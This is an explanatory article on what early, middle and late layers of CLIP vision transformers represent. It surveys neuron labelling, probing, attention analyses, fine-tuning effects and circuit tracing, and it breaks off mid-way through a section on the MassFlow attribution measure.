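# What early, middle and late layers of CLIP vision transformers represent, and where to read or intervene

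## How a CLIP image encoder works and what "early" and "late" mean

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) is a method for training a neural network on pictures and their captions. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). A CLIP-style model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders until matching pictures and captions get similar vectors. Engineers use the image encoder for classification, search and segmentation, and to feed images into language models. New models of this type still appear, such as the April 2026 family described in Hugging Face's *TIPSv2* (2026).

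The image encoder processes a picture through a stack of layers, usually between 12 and 50. Each layer produces intermediate vectors that a researcher can read, label or edit, and which layer to pick depends on what the vectors represent at that depth. Several kinds of experiment suggest a rough order in which the first layers represent colours and textures, and layers from the middle onwards represent objects, scenes and task-specific meaning. The order has exceptions and varies with the measurement method.

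### From pixels to one vector

Most CLIP image encoders are vision transformers (ViTs). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to pieces of an image in place of words.

In the encoder ViT-B/16, B stands for the "Base" size and 16 for the width of a patch in pixels. The encoder cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches of side P, which gives 196 patches for a 224 × 224 pixel image. Each patch contains 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector called a patch token. The encoder adds a learned position embedding to each token, since the tokens otherwise carry no information about where their patches came from. It also inserts one extra vector, the class token, which brings the number of vectors entering the stack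 of layers to 197. The class token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers.

The stack consists of blocks with the same structure but different learned weights. "Block" and "layer" usually both mean one attention step followed by one MLP step.

Attention moves information between positions. Each block of ViT-B has 12 attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value from every token, each of them a short vector. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output for that token is the weighted average of all the tokens' values. This lets a token on the dog's ear take in information from the snout, or from the grass at the edge of the picture.

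The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden units, usually called neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 768 numbers.

Both steps add their output to what was already there. With z for the tokens and LN for a normalisation that rescales them, a block computes

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z)), and then z_new = z′ + MLP(LN(z′)).

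The running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever the first block adds stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can also split it into contributions from individual layers.

After the last block, the encoder takes the class token, normalises it, and multiplies it by a projection matrix. The result, 512 numbers in CLIP's ViT-B and 768 in its ViT-L, lies in the joint image-text space, where CLIP compares images with captions. The encoder drops the 196 patch tokens, which affect the result only through information already passed to the class token.

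The newer models in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead build the image vector with a final attention block that pools over the tokens, and the largest of them has no class token.

### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP measures the match between an image I and a text t by the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

sim(I, t) = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Their lengths play no part.

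During training, the model receives a batch of image-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. Radford and colleagues used 400 million pairs in batches of 32,768, so each batch has about 1.07 billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are true matches. For each image, the model converts that image's similarities to all the captions into probabilities, and the loss is high when the true caption gets a low probability. A second term does the same for each caption across all the images, and the training loss is the average of the two. A learned temperature controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

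This loss depends only on the final vectors and doesn't specify what the earlier blocks should represent. The loss affects those blocks only through their influence on the output, so any division of labour between early and late layers emerges during training, and researchers have to find it by experiment.

The same comparison can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. Each class needs only a sentence describing it, so adding a class means writing another sentence. Suppose the possible answers are dog, cat and car. The text encoder processes "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a car", and the image encoder processes the photograph. Suppose the similarities are 0.27, 0.24 and 0.18. (These numbers are invented, but true matches in CLIP often score far below 1.) With a temperature that multiplies similarities by 100, the scores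 become 27, 24 and 18. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.01%, so the classifier chooses "dog".

### Early, middle and late

CLIP's ViT-B has 12 blocks and its ViT-L has 24. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also defined a "Huge" size with 32, and the three encoders of Bolya and colleagues have 12, 24 and 50. Layer 10 is therefore near the end of one model and a fifth of the way into another. Fractions make the models easier to compare: block l of L sits at depth l/L, and early, middle and late mean the first, second and last third. Counting blocks from 1, that gives:

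| Encoder | Blocks | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 12 | 1–4 | 5–8 | 9–12 |
| ViT-L | 24 | 1–8 | 9–16 | 17–24 |
| Perception Encoder, largest size | 50 | 1–16 | 17–33 | 34–50 |

The division into thirds is a convention, and no network changes abruptly at these borders. Fractional depth also isn't always the best way to match layers across models. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) found that in encoders with 12, 24 and 32 blocks, the last four attention layers supply most of what reaches the output directly. Four layers are a third of the smallest model and an eighth of the largest, so for this property it is better to match layers by their distance from the end.

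Layer numbering is also confusing because papers and software count differently. Gandelsman and colleagues count from 0, so they label a head in the last block of a 24-block model L23.H10. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) counts from 1, so the last layer of a 12-block model is layer 12. In the widely used Transformers library, a program can request a list called `hidden_states`. The list holds one entry for the embeddings and one for the output of each layer, according to documentation quoted in *Hidden states embedding tensors*, a Hugging Face forum thread. A 12-block encoder therefore returns 13 entries, and entry 0 comes from before the first block. Entry 9 is the output of the ninth block, which Gandelsman and colleagues would call layer 8.

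"The output of layer 9" can mean either the residual stream after the block, which includes what earlier blocks added, or only what this block's attention or MLP step adds. Walmer and colleagues read the tokens at the end of each block, while other researchers label the MLP's contribution or its 3,072 hidden neurons. A colour feature from block 2 can still be present in the residual stream at block 9, even if block 9 didn't help produce it.

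### Four questions about one layer

The claim that a layer "carries meaning" can answer four different questions.

To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher runs many images through the network, notes which ones activate the unit most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled units this way in all 12 blocks of several ViTs, including CLIP. Such a label describes the images that activate a unit, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that unit.

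A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the frozen features of one layer to test what information can be read from them. Walmer and colleagues tested layers without training a classifier, by labeling each picture according to the 20 training images with the most similar features. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the class token of a CLIP ViT-B/16 did best at layer 12 of 12, with 75.75% accuracy. Layer 12 was also best for retrieving photographs from a collection of Oxford landmarks. The patch tokens peaked earlier, at layer 9 for carrying an object's outline from one video frame to the next and at layer 8 for finding corresponding points on two similar objects. The best layer therefore depends on the task, even when layers are compared only by what can be read from them. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in an accessible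 form, and CLIP itself may not use it.

A layer's direct effect is the part of the final representation that the layer itself added, excluding anything it changed in later layers. Its indirect effect comes through those later layers, whose input it alters. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that the MLP neurons of a 12-block ViT-B/32 have a negligible direct effect but matter a good deal through the attention layers that come after them. Measuring only direct effects would miss this influence. The neurons with the strongest influence of this kind are in blocks 9 to 11, counted from 1, while the largest direct effects come from attention in blocks 10 to 12.

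Another way to study a layer is to alter it and see what changes. The usual method is mean-ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Other methods include fine-tuning and steering, as well as edits through sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. A small loss after an ablation is weak evidence that a layer does little, because other parts of the network can make up for the missing one. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated all the neurons in the tenth block and let the later layers react, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they removed only what those neurons send through later attention heads to the output, and kept everything else as in the intact model, accuracy was 29.6%. They attribute the gap to this compensation, known as self-repair.

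For a 12-block CLIP model, 8, 10 and 12 can all be reasonable answers to "which layer?", so two researchers who name different layers don't necessarily contradict each other.

### Why the order was not obvious

Researchers had already seen features progress from simple to complex in convolutional networks, the standard image models of the 2010s. These networks slide small filters across the picture, so a unit in the first layer receives input from only a few neighbouring pixels. The region a unit covers widens only as layers are stacked. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, noted that the first layer nearly always learns edge detectors and blobs of colour, whatever the dataset or the training objective. They called these features general and those of the last layer specific, and measured where in the network the change from general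 to specific happens.

Yosinski et al. randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes in half and trained an eight-layer network on one half. They then froze its first n layers and trained new upper layers on the other half. Accuracy barely fell when n was 1 or 2, fell slightly when n was 3, and fell further when n was 4 to 7. Specialisation to the original classes explains only part of this drop. A control network, whose new upper layers were trained on the same classes as its frozen layers, also got worse when the frozen layers ended mid-network. Neighbouring layers had adapted to one another in ways that the new upper layers could not recover. This effect dominated at layers 3 to 5, while at layers 6 and 7 the features had become too specific to the original classes.

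Even the early layers of a ViT can draw on the whole image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found some heads in the lowest layers that attend to most of the image and others that stay close to their own patch. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared ViTs with ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, by measuring how similarly two layers arrange the same set of images. Early and late layers were much more alike in the ViTs than in the ResNets, whose layers fell into distinct lower and higher stages. The residual stream is a large part of the reason. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without the additive connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. These ViTs were trained on labelled images, unlike CLIP, so the result applies to CLIP only to the extent that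 it comes from the shared architecture.

Walmer and colleagues measured the distance between patches that attention connects in CLIP. Many heads in the first layers connect patches across the whole image. The average distance shrinks around layers 3 to 6, then grows again until the last layers contain only long-range heads. In a convolutional network, by contrast, the area of the image that affects each unit grows steadily with each layer.

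Attention in the first block has access to the whole image, but it can only compare and mix patch vectors that hold little more than pixel values and positions. It may take several blocks before the vectors represent anything like "dog". That is a reason to expect simple features first, but the architecture does not guarantee it. Dorszewski and colleagues point out that a ViT could in principle learn complex features in its early layers.

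## Labelling neurons layer by layer: from colours to objects

Dorszewski and colleagues labelled individual neurons to test whether ViTs learn simple features first. They used four ViTs, one of them CLIP, that share a 12-block architecture but differ in their training. A "neuron" here is one of the 768 outputs of a block's MLP step, not one of the 3,072 hidden units inside it, so each model has 9,216 neurons. They looked for an English word to describe each one.

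### How CLIP-Dissect names a neuron

Nobody can inspect that many neurons by eye, so Dorszewski and colleagues used an automatic method. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, introduced a procedure that needs a network to study, a set of probe images and a list of candidate words. The images need no annotations. Dorszewski and colleagues used 113,305 of them, made up of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and 63,305 images from Broden, a collection assembled for labelling neurons. The candidates were the 20,000 most common English words. The procedure has three steps:

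1. A CLIP model encodes all the images and all the words. The dot product of image vector Iᵢ and word vector Tⱼ gives a score Pᵢⱼ for how well word j fits image i.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program records how strongly each neuron responds to each image, as one number per image.
3. For each neuron, the program picks the word that best fits the images with the strongest responses.

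The third step needs a way to score a word t against a neuron k. A softmax over the scores from step 1 turns them into p(t | x), the probability that CLIP gives word t for image x. The score is then

score(t, k) = log E[p(t | Bₖ)] − λ log p(t),

where Bₖ is the set of images that belong to the neuron's concept, and λ is a weight that Oikarinen and Weng set to 1. Nobody knows exactly which images belong to Bₖ, so each image gets a probability of membership q(x). It is 0.998 for the image with the strongest response, falls in a straight line to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all the rest. The expected value is a product over the images:

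E[p(t | Bₖ)] = ∏ₓ [1 + q(x)(p(t | x) − 1)].

An image outside the top hundred contributes a factor of 1, so it doesn't affect the product. A word that doesn't fit the top image at all reduces the product by a factor of 500, and one that doesn't fit the hundredth image reduces it by a factor of about 33. A good label therefore has to fit nearly all of the top images. As an invented example, suppose that the three strongest images are a lawn, a green wall and a lime, and that CLIP gives "green" probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and "grass" probabilities of 0.6, 0.01 and 0.02. "Grass" fits the lawn better, but the product is roughly 0.036 for "green" and 0.0001 for "grass", so the neuron gets the label "green".

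The second term, log p(t), lowers the score of words that fit many neurons in the same layer. Without it, a vague word that suits almost any photograph could become the label for too many neurons.

Oikarinen and Weng checked the method on the last layer of a ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for one ImageNet class, so the correct label is known. Choosing from the 1,000 class names, the method found the exact name for 95% of the neurons. Hidden neurons are harder to label, and in a separate check of 500 randomly chosen neurons, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5%.

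The method always returns a word, even for a neuron that responds to nothing in particular. Dorszewski and colleagues therefore kept only the neurons that scored above the average for their layer. In CLIP this threshold averaged 0.17, close to the cutoff of 0.16 that Oikarinen and Weng suggested after a user study. About 309 of the 768 neurons in each CLIP layer passed.

### Colours fade and objects take over

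Together, the surviving neurons had 1,450 different words as labels. Dorszewski and colleagues sorted these words into categories with the help of two chatbots, then corrected the result by hand. The colour category has 45 words, textures and materials 74, natural elements and organisms 254, and objects and machines 449.

In the first block, colour is the main category in all four models. Colour labels decline with depth and have almost vanished by the last block. Textures and materials are common in the early and middle blocks, then become less common but never disappear. Objects, machines, animals, plants and other natural elements make up a small share of labels at first but dominate the late blocks.

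The number of different labels also grows, from fewer than 100 in an early block to around twice as many in a late one. The number of labelled neurons hardly changes, so labels repeat less often in the late block. In the supervised model, 19 neurons in the first block have the label "green", while labels in later layers usually occur once or twice. Some of this growth probably reflects the English language. With only 45 colour words in use, a block full of colour neurons can't have as many different labels as a block full of object neurons, however finely it distinguishes shades.

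Dorszewski and colleagues also measured the visual complexity of what each neuron responds to, without using word labels. They ran the five images that most activated each neuron through ICNet, a network trained on human ratings of how complex 9,600 images look. Average complexity rose steadily with depth in three of the four models, including CLIP. In DINOv2, it peaked in the middle blocks, dipped, and rose again at the end.

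They also labelled a ResNet-50, whose narrow early filters favour simple features. It showed the same sequence, with a larger share of textures in the middle layers than the ViTs. The ViTs therefore show much the same order without having narrow early filters.

### How far to trust the labels

When CLIP is the network being studied, one CLIP model is used to label the neurons of another. Oikarinen and Weng note that their method works well only for images and concepts that CLIP itself handles well, so the labels will probably share any blind spots CLIP has. This is a good reason to doubt individual labels, but it doesn't easily explain the trend with depth, because the same image-word scores are used for every block.

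Low-level features are a bigger problem, because the method records one number per image and ignores where in the image a neuron responds. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that this makes low-level concepts harder to detect, and that the method sometimes gives a neuron too high-level a label. Such errors would put object words on early neurons, which would hide the progression from colours to objects rather than create it.

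The vocabulary may also distort the labels, because common English has many words for objects but few for a diagonal edge or a bright patch in the upper left corner. A neuron that detects such an edge will either fall below the threshold or receive the nearest available word, perhaps a colour or a texture. The labels are therefore better evidence that early neurons detect simple features than that they mostly detect colour.

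In every ViT, more than half of the neurons fall below the threshold and so have no clear label. Roughly this result is guaranteed, because the threshold is the layer's average score. A similar share of neurons therefore passes in each block, so the results can't be used to tell whether some blocks are easier to interpret than others. Dorszewski and colleagues point this out, and add that many neurons respond to several unrelated things and that models typically encode more concepts than they have neurons.

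In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) visualised features instead of labelling them with words. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the image activated a chosen feature as strongly as possible. This worked for the 3,072 hidden units of the MLP step, but not for the queries, keys and values of attention, which seemed to pack too many features into 768 numbers. The MLP images went from edges and textures in shallow layers to parts and then whole objects in deep ones. So the order doesn't depend on CLIP's word labels or on the particular neurons that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled.

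Sparse autoencoders are one way to deal with neurons that have mixed meanings. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained them on CLIP's ViT-L at layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22, counted from 0. Each autoencoder represents the 1,024 numbers of a patch token using a dictionary of 32,768 features. Lim and colleagues looked at the images that activate these features and found mainly colours, positions and simple textures in the early layers, objects in the middle layers, and whole scenes and events in the late layers. They chose layer 18, about four fifths of the way through the model, for their work on objects.

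This comparison rests on example images and gives no counts per layer. It also adds a step from objects to scenes, which the neuron labels only partly support. In the CLIP model that Dorszewski and colleagues studied, the share of labels for places and buildings stayed roughly constant with depth. Labels for activities did become more common, and a neuron for "fishing" or "golf" might be close to what Lim and colleagues call an event.

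The last block's MLP neurons may add little about colour, since almost none of them have colour labels, but attention in the same block still handles it. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a method for interpreting CLIP's attention heads from their weights. In a ViT-B/32, head 2 of layer 11 (the last layer, counting from 0) encodes colours. One of its main directions, for example, matches the phrase "shades of white". Someone who wants to read or remove colour therefore can't assume that it is confined to the first few blocks.

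### The same order without captions

Training on captions, which are full of nouns, could explain the object neurons in CLIP's late layers. The other three ViTs did not learn from captions, so comparing them with CLIP tests this explanation.

| Model | What it learned from | How its labels stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Class labels in ImageNet-21k | Most different concepts; many organisms in late blocks |
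| DINOv2 | Agreement between altered views of 142 million unlabelled images | Places and activities peak in the middle; objects jump in the last block |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of images | Fewest different concepts; textures make up almost half of the middle blocks |
| CLIP | Images paired with captions | Most objects in most blocks; activities reach about 25% in late blocks |

All four models show colours first, textures next and objects late. Language supervision therefore can't be the only cause of the progression. The models were trained on different images as well as by different methods, so a particular difference between them, such as DINOv2's late jump in objects, may not come from the training method alone.

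Walmer and colleagues had already compared more kinds of training, using a measure without words. They took 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, extracted the class token after each block, and had an algorithm called k-means sort the tokens into 50 clusters without seeing the classes. Cluster purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster:

purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ nₖⱼ,

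where N is the number of images and nₖⱼ counts the images of class j in cluster k. Purity is 1 if every cluster contains a single class.

The six models were a supervised ViT, CLIP, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT. DINO (the forerunner of DINOv2) and MoCo-v3 learn by matching different views of the same image, while MAE and BEiT learn by reconstructing hidden parts. Purity improved with depth in all six, except in BEiT's last layers. The supervised model ended with the highest purity, followed by CLIP, with DINO and MoCo-v3 close behind. MAE and BEiT were lowest but still above chance, even though their training did not require the class token to represent the whole image.

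Walmer and colleagues repeated the test on patch tokens. They used outlines drawn by people to average the tokens covering each object or object part, then clustered the averages. Purity again tended to rise with depth, but it peaked around layers 9 to 11 of 12 and then fell slightly. The last block gives the purest clusters for whole images, but a slightly earlier one may be better for extracting a vector for one object in a crowded picture.

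A training task can reverse the progression, as it does in BEiT. BEiT has to predict the content of hidden patches at its output, without a separate decoder to turn features back into image content. Its late features are more similar to its early features than to its middle ones. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the last blocks act as a decoder and rebuild local detail. MAE has a separate decoder, used only during training. Its base-size model does not show the reversal seen in BEiT, but its larger models do to some extent.

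Middle and late layers can align with language even in a vision model trained without text. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) compared vision models, mainly DINOv2, with language models trained separately on text. Using 1,000 captioned photographs, they fitted a linear map from the features of a vision layer to the features a language model computed from the captions. They measured alignment by how well the map predicted features for pairs left out of the fitting.

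Early vision layers predicted every language layer poorly. Prediction improved through the middle and later vision layers, which best matched the higher language layers. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not noticeably reduce alignment. Removing the background did reduce it, and removing the foreground objects reduced it further. These edits tested only the penultimate block, but they suggest that alignment there depends more on what the picture shows than on its colours.

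If captions don't cause the order, the cause may be that the networks all process photographs in successive steps. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need several nonlinear steps, which fits the fact that ResNets show the same order. The number of steps may set a minimum, while training spreads the computation over the available blocks. This would fit another observation by Walmer and colleagues. In the 24-block versions of CLIP and the supervised ViT, class-token purity rises with fractional depth much as it does in the shallower versions, so each block of the deeper models contributes about half as much. If only a fixed number of steps mattered, the deeper models should reach the same purity at the same block number as the shallower ones.

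### What captions do change

CLIP's most distinctive labels are for activities, which account for around a quarter of the labelled neurons in late blocks. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that this comes from captions, which often describe what people are doing. For example, an image whose class label is just "golf ball" may have a caption about somebody playing golf.

Ghiasi and colleagues also found features for broader categories. One feature in layer 10 of a CLIP ViT responds to skulls, tombstones, bloody weapons and zombies, which look quite different but all relate to death. Another responds to disco balls, speakers, record players and a performer, all linked to music. In the ViTs trained only to classify images, they found features for single objects and common backgrounds instead.

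Some of CLIP's unusual features appear well before the final layers. A feature in the fifth layer responds to pictures made of distinct images side by side, and Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that it helps to match captions such as "before and after". Their evidence is a synthetic image and a few photographs, and a detector for sharp vertical boundaries might give similar results. If they are right, some features useful for language appear before the last third of the layers.

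*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the share of features tied to objects, abstract ideas and text grows with depth in CLIP. DINO shows the same broad trend, but its shift towards features dominated by text is substantially weaker.

In the clustering tests by Walmer and colleagues, CLIP and the supervised model were far better than the other models at grouping whole objects, but DINO and MoCo-v3 did better than CLIP at grouping parts of objects. A caption is more likely to mention a dog than its ear, so training on captions may do less to keep parts distinct. Class information also emerged earlier in DINO and MoCo-v3, and CLIP caught up only in the later layers. A model trained without captions could be the better starting point for a task that depends on parts or requires reading from an early layer.

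### Gradual in the labels, abrupt in the attention

The neuron labels change gradually, and nothing in them marks a block where colour stops and meaning begins. CLIP's attention changes much more suddenly.

*HERO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared layers by their maps of how much attention the class token pays to each patch. The maps fell into two groups. In ViT-L, the maps from layers 1 to 12 resembled one another, as did those from layers 13 to 24, but the two groups were much less alike. In ViT-B, the split came between layers 6 and 7.

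Li and colleagues then examined ViT-L's attention maps for two photographs. In the first few layers, attention was spread widely, often over textures and background such as sky or water. It then concentrated on the main objects, and began to spread out again near the midpoint. Just after the midpoint, it narrowed sharply to a few background patches and mostly stayed there. Walmer and colleagues saw a similar change in CLIP and in the supervised ViT, but not in DINO or MoCo-v3. They suggest that the scene's layout has already been processed by the later layers, which compute the final output.

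Attention leaves the objects at about the depth where object neurons become common, but both findings can be true. An attention map shows which positions the class token takes information from, and the vector at a position can contain more than the content of its own patch. By the second half of the network, the vector for a patch of sky has passed through many layers that could add information from the rest of the picture.

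Li and colleagues tested what the two groups of patches contribute using LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives its visual input from CLIP. They gave it only the tenth of patch tokens with the most attention, either in layers 4 to 8 or in layers 12 to 23. GPT-4o graded LLaVA's captions from 1 to 5. For getting objects right, captions scored 3.6 when the patches were chosen using layers 4 to 8, and 1.9 when they were chosen using layers 12 to 23. The later layers' patches did better on descriptions of the scene as a whole. The early-to-middle layers are thus the better source for locating the main object from attention, although the best layer differed between the two photographs (layer 4 worked well for a ship, while a street scene needed layer 9).

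A third measurement puts much of the change near the end. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, collected images for 1,000 visual concepts and asked how much space each concept takes up among a layer's vectors. For each concept they found the average direction of 50 image vectors and drew a region around it just large enough to include all 50, with limits on both angle and length. They then tested the region on new images. Their disentanglement score is

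Dis = ρ⁺ / (ρ⁺ + ρ⁻),

where ρ⁺ is the share of new images with the concept that fall inside the region, and ρ⁻ is the same share for images without it. A score of 0.5 means that the region doesn't separate the two at all.

In several image encoders, the score rose markedly towards the final layers, but the averages over all layers were low, at 0.551 for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and 0.533 for its ViT-L/14. In ViT-B/32, a typical region contained 94% of the new images with the concept, and the score implies that it also contained roughly 77% of those without it. This is partly due to the method, because one unusual image can stretch the whole region. A linear probe could still separate two concepts whose regions overlap heavily. The result therefore suggests that CLIP groups concepts more compactly in late layers, but it is weak evidence about whether earlier layers contain them.

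Tang and colleagues also trained a CLIP model from scratch and tracked the regions during training. Between the tenth epoch and the end, the average angular spread in the final block shrank from about 0.61 to 0.28 (measured as 1 minus the cosine of the angle), while the regions in blocks 2 to 8 became wider. CLIP's loss compares only the final vectors, so it acts most directly on the last block when it pulls similar images together. That may be why concepts become compact there, while the middle blocks can still preserve differences between images of the same thing.

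### After fine-tuning on birds and blood cells

If training determines what the late layers represent, further training should change the labels of their neurons. Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, DINOv2 and the supervised ViT on two tasks, then labelled the neurons again. One task was to recognise 200 species of birds in images similar to those the models had seen before. The other was to sort microscope images of blood cells, which are very different from everyday photographs, into eight classes.

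The number of different concepts fell on average across the three models, mainly in the late layers. After training on blood cells, more neurons had labels for colours and textures, and fewer had labels for organisms, objects and activities, which fits a task where colour and shape matter most. After training on birds, colour labels also increased, textures stayed about the same, and most other categories shrank. Labels for natural elements and organisms, the category that includes birds, rose only a little.

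That average combines very different results for the three models. After fine-tuning, labels for organisms became much more common in CLIP's late layers but hardly changed in DINOv2 and the supervised ViT, which already had many such neurons. CLIP was still the least accurate on the birds, at 80%, compared with 84% for the supervised ViT and 87% for DINOv2. On blood cells, all three reached 98% or 99%.

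Dorszewski and colleagues describe some of the lost concepts as forgotten, and connect this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The labels alone can't establish this, because a concept that loses its dedicated neuron may still be readable from a combination of others, and they did not test the fine-tuned models on their old tasks in these experiments. A large shift in labels also doesn't show that a model has adapted well, since DINOv2's labels changed least on the bird task and it had the highest accuracy.

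## Tracing how simple features are combined into objects

Neuron labels show that colours are common in early layers and objects in late ones, but they don't show whether the later features depend on the earlier ones. A network could detect green in block 2 and apples in block 9 without using the green feature to compute the apple feature. Researchers look for such dependence by tracing circuits, which are small sets of connected features in successive layers that account for much of a particular output.

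*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a way to trace how simple features are combined into objects for whole images, and applies it to three 12-block encoders: CLIP's ViT-B/16, DINOv2 and a supervised ViT.

### Replacing the residual stream with features

The residual replacement model is a simplified stand-in for a ViT, with a list of interpretable features in place of the residual stream at each layer. Finding the circuit for one image takes four steps:

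1. A sparse autoencoder for each layer turns a token's vector x into a longer list of feature activations z, keeps only the k largest, and rebuilds the vector from them: z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), and x̂ = W_dec z + b. The part it fails to rebuild, x − x̂, stays in the model as an "error" node.
2. The program averages each feature over all the tokens, so that a feature becomes one node per layer instead of hundreds.
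3. It estimates how much each feature u affects the class score through a feature d in the next layer.
4. Starting at the last layer, it selects the k features that matter most for the class. It then moves back one layer at a time, each time choosing the k features with the strongest connections to those already selected.

The estimate in step 3 is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′),

where m is the score of the target class minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. As an invented example, suppose a "button" feature has an activation of 5 and a median of 1. If each unit of "button" adds 0.5 units of "phone", and each unit of "phone" adds 0.2 to the class score, the connection has an importance of 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4. This is an estimate from gradients, which are noisy in ViTs, so the researchers also applied a correction to them.

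### A tennis ball in CLIP

The method found the following circuit in CLIP for a picture of a tennis ball. Layer numbers start at 0, and L4#703 means feature 703 at layer 4.

| Layer | Features | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | L0#214, L1#17 | The background of the ball |
| 2–3 | L2#41, L3#838 | The texture of the ball |
| 4 | L4#703, L4#1406 | Edges on both sides; the lower edge |
| 5 | L5#540 | A round object |
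| 6 | L6#0 | Several round objects |
| 7–8 | L7#139, L8#274 | A ball |
| 9 | L9#957 | The stripes on a tennis ball |

The clearest combination is between layers 4 and 5, where features for edges on different sides of the ball lead to a feature for round objects. That feature's name, "several round objects", is odd for an image of a single ball. People named the features from the images and patches that activate them most, so a name can fit a particular image poorly.

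CLIP's circuit for a mobile phone starts with a feature for uniform blue colour (L3#1379) and continues to features for a keypad (L6#688), a device with buttons (L7#518), a device that displays the time (L8#520) and a communication device (L9#1163 and L10#1382). The button feature, L7#518, also appears in the circuit for an oscilloscope, so different objects can share intermediate features. In the oscilloscope circuit, a layer 9 feature for a red line feeds a layer 10 "wire" feature, so simple features can still contribute at this depth.

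### How much of the model a circuit captures

To test a circuit, the researchers set every feature outside it to its median activation and measured how much of the class score survived. Faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the score with only the circuit intact, m(G) is the score with all features intact, and m(∅) is the score with none. If these are 8, 10 and 2, faithfulness is 75%. The researchers calculated it for circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, and reported the area under the resulting curve. They used 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

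CLIP's circuits scored 82.3% on faithfulness, compared with 27.0% for randomly chosen features and 32.4% for circuits made of ordinary neurons. Without the gradient correction, they scored only 52.2%. Removing each circuit and leaving everything else intact eliminated 99.7% of the score, averaged in the same way. But removing random features eliminated 84.4%, so this test separates good circuits from bad ones less well.

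Both tests use only the final score. To test the connections inside the circuit, the researchers removed its features at one layer and measured how far the activations of its later features fell. They call this measure causality. The average drop for CLIP was 53.8%, compared with 31.1% for random circuits. This is the most direct evidence that the later features depend on the earlier ones, although the difference is smaller than for faithfulness.

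The 82.3% is an average over circuits of many sizes, so it is a better measure of the method than of any one circuit diagram. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, recommends such averages for comparing methods rather than individual circuits. The circuits that people can read have about three features per layer, but the average also includes circuits of other sizes.

### Where the flow is strongest

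*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* reaches a different conclusion about which layers matter. It studies how a CLIP ViT-B/32 recognises abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and fire. It uses transcoders, which are sparse networks that take the same input as an MLP and predict its output as a sum of learned features. Each of the 12 layers has its own transcoder with 49,152 features.

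Their measure, MassFlow, distributes credit for the answer backwards through the circuit. The answer starts with a credit of 1 and divides it among the features that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. Those features divide their credit in the same way. For a feature s,

MF(s) = Σₜ [A(s→t) / Σᵣ A(r→t)] · MF(t),

where A(s→t) is the contribution of s to a later feature t, and r runs over all the features with a positive contribution to t.

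Suppose a late "face" feature contributes 3 to the answer and an early "red" feature contributes 1. MassFlow gives "face" a credit of 0.75 and "red" a credit of 0.25. If "face" depends entirely on "red", MassFlow also passes the 0.75 back to "red", which ends with 1. The two credits add up to 1.75 because MassFlow counts the same credit again at each step back, so the layer totals aren't shares of a whole.

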